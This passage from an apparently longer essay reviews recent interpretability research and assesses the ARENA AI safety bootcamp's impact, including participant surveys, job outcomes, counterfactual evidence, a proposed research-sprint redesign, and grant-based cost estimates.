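They have competition there too. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe internal activity in ordinary text and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The description replaces the list of features and is something a person can read.

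The larger goal has changed as well. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that the Google DeepMind team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems that bear more directly on safety. McDougall co-authored this too. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic. Both teams still look inside models. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and presented a new variant.

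Some researchers now doubt that superposition is as important in real networks as the toy model suggested. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in a well-known early vision model, and that most neurons can be understood without a second network to untangle them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Both results concern trained networks, so they don't affect the pentagon's arithmetic, but they weaken the reason for teaching it first.

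This is still disputed. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each word or word fragment to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, someone interpreting a large model neuron by neuron would have to follow a great many at once.

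## What is known about its impact

ARENA does not seem to have published an impact report on the third run. Its reports on the fifth to eighth runs each open with a link to the previous run's report, but the *ARENA 4.0 Impact Report* has no such link. There is no public count of how many of the eleven participants went on to work as research engineers.

The closest thing to a result comes from ARENA's July 2024 call for the fourth run. ARENA said that alumni of the first three runs had become safety engineers at Apollo Research, Anthropic, OpenAI and METR (which tests AI models for dangerous abilities), joined the research programmes MATS and LASR, or started their own organisations. The three runs had at least 32 participants in total, but ARENA gave no numbers for these outcomes and did not separate the runs, so its statement does not give a placement rate for the third. Many of the successes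 probably came from the first two runs, because participants in the third had finished only five months earlier.

That leaves the runs on either side, which had different participants and partly different material.

### The second run

All 16 people who answered O'Rourke and McDougall's exit survey in 2023 agreed that they had gained practical skills they would need in their ideal job, 14 of them strongly. Thirteen strongly agreed that they had more valuable connections in the field. Only five strongly agreed that they were now more confident of being a good fit for the field, while seven agreed, three were neutral and one disagreed.

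By the time of the report, OpenAI had hired one participant for an evaluations team, and another had reached the final interview rounds for a research engineering job at DeepMind. Recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic had also contacted ARENA right after the run to ask about promising participants. This is a good sign, although recruiters may value ARENA's selection of participants more than its teaching.

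Many of the participants were undergraduates who would not be looking for jobs for another year or two. O'Rourke and McDougall therefore planned to contact everyone after about six months to ask whether the skills and contacts they gained at ARENA had helped them get their current position and do well in it. The answers would have been much more useful than an exit survey, but they do not seem to be public, and ARENA's later reports only cover the period up to the last day of the programme.

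### From the fourth run to the eighth

The table shows what participants reported on that last day. A confirmed role is a full-time job or research position in AI safety starting within four months. The last column is participants' average estimate of how long they would have taken to learn the material alone.

| Run | Participants | Confirmed roles | Applying or planning to | Weeks to learn alone |
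|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third (January 2024) | 11 | No figures | No figures | No figures |
| Fourth (September 2024) | 33 | 4 | 24 | 10.2 |
| Fifth (April 2025) | 28 | 8 | 19 | 9.3 |
| Sixth (September 2025) | 27 | 4 | 23 | 10.8 |
| Seventh (January 2026) | 29 | None reported | 24 | 9.4 |
| Eighth (May 2026) | 26 | 6 | 13 | 9.6 |

Another four participants in the seventh run and six in the eighth were already in a hiring process. The summary of ARENA's report gives the figure of 24 for the seventh run, but the body gives 14 participants applying and 11 planning to apply, a total of 25. That total leaves no room for one participant who, according to the summary, worked on alignment part-time and did not plan to go full-time.

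Most of the participants with confirmed roles already had their offers when they arrived, so ARENA did not get them those jobs. According to ARENA's report on the fifth run, this was true of most of the eight, who wanted the course so that they could do those jobs better. In the eighth run, according to ARENA, all six already had offers.

ARENA has also counted the job opportunities it attributes to the programme, which are far fewer. Its report on the sixth run lists one part-time role and at least two hiring processes. The seventh run had one hiring process and the eighth had two. ARENA called the two in the eighth run "counterfactual placements", although neither person had received a job offer yet. The total across the three runs is one part-time job and at least five applications in progress among 82 people. The true effect could easily be larger, since most people do not find a job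 within five weeks of starting a course.

The number of participants applying or planning to apply is weak evidence of ARENA's effect, because one of its main selection criteria is how likely someone is to pursue AI safety. Participants' average confidence that the field was right for them rose from 7.7 to 8.2 out of 10 in the fourth run and from 7.4 to 8.7 in the eighth. Two people in the fourth run became less confident, which ARENA reasonably considers useful to find out.

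### Ten weeks of study in four

Participants in ARENA's fourth run estimated that they would have needed 10.2 weeks to learn the content on their own, even with ARENA's materials.

The estimates for the separate weeks were 2.3 for fundamentals, 3.7 for interpretability, 1.6 for evaluations and 3.2 for reinforcement learning, which add up to 10.8. The optional first week probably explains the difference. Only 25 of the 33 participants took it, and counting the other eight as needing no time for it lowers the total to about 10.2. In the reports on the next four runs, the total is the sum of the weekly averages.

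The third run had no evaluations week. The three weeks it shared with the fourth account for 9.2 of the estimated 10.8 weeks of solo study, so its participants might well have given a similar estimate for their taught material. This is a guess based on another cohort's answers, which are themselves guesses, because people who have just taken a course cannot observe how long solo study would have taken them. Li, Hindmarch and Fox also did not specify how many hours of solo study a week they had in mind.

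The estimates may also depend on how much of the material participants covered. For interpretability, the average fell from 3.2 weeks in the seventh run to 2.4 in the eighth, when ARENA had just added a lot of material and some participants got only about halfway through the week's exercises. If participants were estimating the time to learn what they had actually learned, covering less would lower their estimates. That seems right as a measure of ARENA's usefulness, but it would make the runs hard to compare.

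One participant in the eighth run thought speed was the wrong thing to look at. They wrote that the main benefit was that ARENA "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Someone like this realistically wouldn't have finished the material without ARENA, so an estimate in weeks misses most of the benefit.

From the fifth run on, ARENA asked participants to rate their skills before and after the programme. In the eighth run, average confidence rose from 3.0 to 6.0 out of 10 in reinforcement learning, and from 2.9 to 7.6 in building an agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Some participants in the sixth run said they had rated themselves too high at the start because they hadn't realised how much they didn't know, which made their improvement look smaller than it was.

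ARENA responded by asking later cohorts how accurate their first ratings had been. In the seventh run, roughly equal numbers said their ratings had been too high, too low and about right. In the eighth, most said they had been about right. This helps a little, but it uses a third self-assessment to check the first two. A short coding test on the first and last days would be better evidence, and ARENA already gives applicants a coding test.

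### What would have happened anyway

The figures above don't measure ARENA's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what participants did afterwards and what they would have done without the programme. O'Rourke and McDougall acknowledged in 2023 that this is difficult to measure, because people could learn the same skills on other programmes or, less rigorously, online.

The selection process makes it harder to tell how much ARENA helped its participants. ARENA chose 33 people from about 350 applicants for the fourth run, and the eighth had 571 applicants for 26 eventual places. People who pass a coding test and an interview against that much competition would often do well without a bootcamp. Some were already in the field. ARENA listed eight of the 28 participants in the fifth run as alignment researchers. Another participant in that run, Liza Tennant, was a guest speaker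 in the reinforcement learning week and had become a researcher at Google DeepMind by the sixth run, a few months later. Someone who could already lecture on part of the course had good prospects before taking it.

To separate ARENA's effect from its selection of participants, someone would have to follow a similar group who did not attend, most obviously the applicants who only just missed out. They are probably about as able as those who only just got in, so if those who got in do clearly better later, ability is unlikely to be the whole reason.

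James Hindmarch, who leads ARENA, wrote in a comment under *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* that the team had looked at applicants on the margin of admission and found that attending had an effect. The analysis is unpublished, and he did not give the size of the effect, the outcome measured or the number of people. This is the best evidence that ARENA changes careers, but outsiders cannot check it. The analysis may not include the third run, and even if it does, few of that run's eleven participants can have been near the borderline.

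Another useful comparison would be with people who were accepted but couldn't attend, of whom there were 22 across the fifth, seventh and eighth runs. They had met the same admission standard as participants, although some may have missed the programme for reasons that also affect careers. One person turned down a place on the sixth run for a job.

A cheaper improvement would be to ask ARENA alumni later how the programme influenced particular outcomes, as MATS has done with its own alumni. One of them replied that MATS had made the outcome somewhat better and brought it forward by more than six months. Such answers are still self-reported, but they at least address what difference the programme made.

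### Exercises or research sprints

Hindmarch also conceded that the effect on marginal applicants might come from signalling. Attending ARENA could help someone's career because of what they learned, or because a fellowship is more likely to interview someone with ARENA on their CV. Comparing applicants just above and just below the admission bar cannot separate the two, since those admitted got both the teaching and the credential.

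The proposal he was replying to, written by a former ARENA participant and teaching assistant who had become a research manager at MATS, makes the case for signalling. It argues that ARENA's exercises teach the wrong thing. They are small and self-contained, and each has a right answer and tests to confirm it, whereas a researcher has to decide what to try, set up the infrastructure, and judge whether the result means anything.

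One argument is that ARENA works mainly as a signal. Many participants had already done safety research before they came, and at least four people who took ARBOx, a two-week version of ARENA in Oxford, went on to selective fellowships. If two weeks are enough for that, it is unclear what ARENA's other three weeks add.

Neither point is strong. Hindmarch replied that ARBOx alumni could equally have succeeded because a structured curriculum makes people better applicants. Another commenter noted that someone who takes ARENA after MATS is unlikely to be doing it for their CV, because MATS looks at least as good on one. The author then said that "signaling" might be the wrong word, and that the four would probably have got their fellowships anyway. That last claim raises the selection problem again, which is harder to answer.

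An ARBOx organiser replied with survey data. On average, participants rated their agreement that the course had developed their technical skills at 9.15 out of 10, much higher than their agreement with statements about signalling. But surveying participants is a poor test of signalling, because they rarely learn why a fellowship accepted them.

The proposal was to replace the taught weeks with four one-week research projects, after an optional week on engineering tools and working habits. Applicants would already have to know the main ideas in ARENA's notebooks, and MATS participants could act as mentors.

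Hindmarch liked the idea of four weeks of research as a separate programme. He expected it to be more effective than ARENA for people who had already mastered ARENA's material, but doubted that many such people would apply, since most struggle to get through the notebooks alone. The comment from the eighth run about structure and motivation supports him. He also thought that the field had plenty of research programmes but fewer that teach skills, and that beginners would need more help from teaching assistants on open-ended projects.

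The author replied that applicants wouldn't need to finish every notebook. As a participant, they had worked on only two of the five large notebooks at the end of the interpretability week, but they were still able to teach that week later by skimming the rest. They agreed that attending ARENA was better than not attending, and said the disagreement was over whether four weeks of research would be better still, which nobody has tested.

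An ARENA alumnus who had since completed MATS mostly agreed with the proposal. They thought the most valuable material would fit into a week, and that solving the exercises had not made them much better at research. They most valued the confidence, the friendships, the people at LISA and the validation of getting in. They added that coding agents now handle many of the details that fill the notebooks.

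That last objection is much weaker for January 2024, when AI coding tools were far less capable and engineers had to write more of the details by hand. The third run was also closer to the proposal than its critics might expect. Its plan gave a quarter of the time to replicating a paper, where participants have to make many of these decisions themselves, although they know from the published result roughly what they should find.

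### Cost-effectiveness

A reader commenting on the *ARENA 4.0 Impact Report* complained that they couldn't judge whether the programme was good value without knowing its cost. They also doubted that five weeks with all expenses paid was a cheap way to discover that AI safety isn't for you, compared with a weekend hackathon.

ARENA replied that it was confident it was among the most cost-effective technical training programmes in AI safety. It pointed to its selective admissions, the four participants with jobs and the 24 looking for them, and the low cost of each extra participant, since it paid for travel and housing but not stipends. It did not give a total cost. Another reader then found the grant and asked whether it had paid for the run and what the four with jobs would have done otherwise. ARENA does not seem to have answered publicly.

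The grant was for £245,895, according to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024). Divided among 33 participants, it comes to about £7,450 each. Dividing the £100,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended in November 2023 among the third run's eleven participants gives about £9,100 each.

Neither figure is necessarily the cost per place, because ARENA may have had other income, spent some of the grant money on other work or kept some for later. Open Philanthropy was also paying separately towards the LISA office, and the November grant was not tied to a particular run.

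The third run looks cheaper than the second, as the organisers had wanted. Its two grants, to Conjecture and AI Safety Support, came to about $370,000. That is about $23,000 per participant if the 16 people who answered the survey were the whole cohort, and less if there were more.

Grants have since grown. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of £845,790. If this paid only for the fifth, sixth and seventh runs, it would come to about £10,100 for each of 84 participants, though ARENA also develops teaching material and a website for people who don't attend in London.

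ARENA is right that an extra participant costs little. In the third run, one more would have cost at most £2,000 in travel, housing and visa payments, plus meals and a desk. That figure is useful for deciding whether to admit a twelfth participant, but a funder deciding whether the programme should exist needs the full cost, and should probably add the participants' time. Ten people in the fourth run had more than four years' experience as software engineers, and five weeks of their salaries could be about as much as the grant money spent on them.

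The 2024 grant comes to about £61,000 for each of the four people with jobs. That figure would be useful only if all four needed ARENA to find such a job and the programme did nothing for the other 29.

It would also leave out everyone who uses the exercises elsewhere. In 2023, six of the 15 people in Neel Nanda's MATS cohort named ARENA's material among the three resources that had helped them most. O'Rourke and McDougall considered teaching in person one of the fastest ways to find problems with the material. The third run presumably helped find problems in the sparse autoencoder exercises, which were only weeks old, and any improvements would have reached many more than eleven people.
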